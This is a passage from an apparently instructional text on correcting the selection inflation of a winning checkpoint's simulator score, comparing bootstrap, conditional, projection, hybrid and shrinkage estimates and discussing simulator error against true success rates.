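A bootstrap estimates the inflation by repeating the selection on resampled data. The team draws 100 scenes at random from its 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes all 50 scores, finds the new winner, and subtracts that checkpoint's original score from its new one. The average difference over many repetitions is the estimated inflation. Resampling whole scenes preserves the correlation between checkpoints, so the team doesn't need to model it. *Valuing Winners* traces the general approach to Efron and Tibshirani's 1993 textbook.

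Like the parametric bootstrap, this bootstrap corrects too little when the checkpoints are close, because it treats the original scores as the true rates. For 50 equally good checkpoints with independent noise, it estimates 7.8 points of inflation instead of 11.0, so a winner with a true rate of 60 percent still gets a corrected score of about 63. More rollouts shrink both figures in proportion, so the bootstrap always misses about 29 percent of the inflation in an exact tie. A team can avoid this problem by scoring each resample's winner only on the scenes left out of that resample, usually about 37 of the 100.

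### Compared with shrinkage

The next table applies each method to the same result, a winner at 79 percent and a runner-up at 77. The shrinkage estimate uses the weight of 0.68 that the team would calculate from its scores in the flawed simulator.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | What the 95% refers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 79% | 69 to 89% | A checkpoint chosen before the test |
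| Conditional | 72% | 34 to 88% | Tests that this checkpoint wins |
| Projection | none | 63 to 95% | All tests, whichever checkpoint wins |
| Hybrid | 72% | 60 to 88% | All tests, whichever checkpoint wins |
| Shrinkage | 73% | 65 to 81% | All pools, if the assumed bell curve is right |

The conditional and shrinkage estimates are close here by coincidence. The shrinkage estimate would be 73 percent whatever the runner-up scored, but the conditional estimate would be 63 percent if the runner-up had scored 78 and 77 percent if it had scored 75. Shrinkage has the shortest interval because it also uses the assumption that long-run scores near 60 percent are common and scores near 80 percent are rare.

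Andrews and colleagues tested what happens when such assumptions are wrong. For each of the 50 largest US commuting zones, they treated published estimates of children's later incomes by neighbourhood as the truth, added noise, and selected the top third of neighbourhoods. Ordinary 95 percent intervals for the selected group almost never contained the true average. Intervals from empirical Bayes shrinkage contained it between less than 1 percent and over 90 percent of the time, depending on the zone, while conditional and hybrid intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time in every zone. Shrinkage estimates still usually had the smallest typical error. A team therefore has good reason to use shrinkage for a single best guess, but if it has to guarantee a minimum, it needs an interval whose coverage does not depend on the assumed bell curve.

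In a simulator, new rollouts often make both unnecessary. Re-scoring the winner on 500 new rollouts gives an interval of about ±4 points for its long-run score, which is narrower than any in the table. Post-selection intervals are more useful for real trials or finished benchmarks, where new data are expensive or unavailable.

### Long-run simulator score and true success rate

All these intervals estimate the long-run simulator score when they are computed from simulator rollouts. If the simulator has 5 points of policy-specific error, as in the running example, a projection interval from 100 rollouts per checkpoint contains the winner's long-run score about 99 percent of the time but its true success rate only about 75 percent. With 10,000 rollouts per checkpoint, the interval shrinks to ±1.6 points and contains the true rate in only about 4 percent of pools. Scores from real trials don't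 have this problem, because their long-run value is the true success rate.

A team that knew the size of the simulator error could include it in the standard error. If the errors were independent between checkpoints and had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would rise from 4.9 to 7.0 points. The projection interval for the true rate, after subtracting any shared bias, would then run from 56 to 100 percent. As with shrinkage, the team would need real trials to estimate the 5 points.
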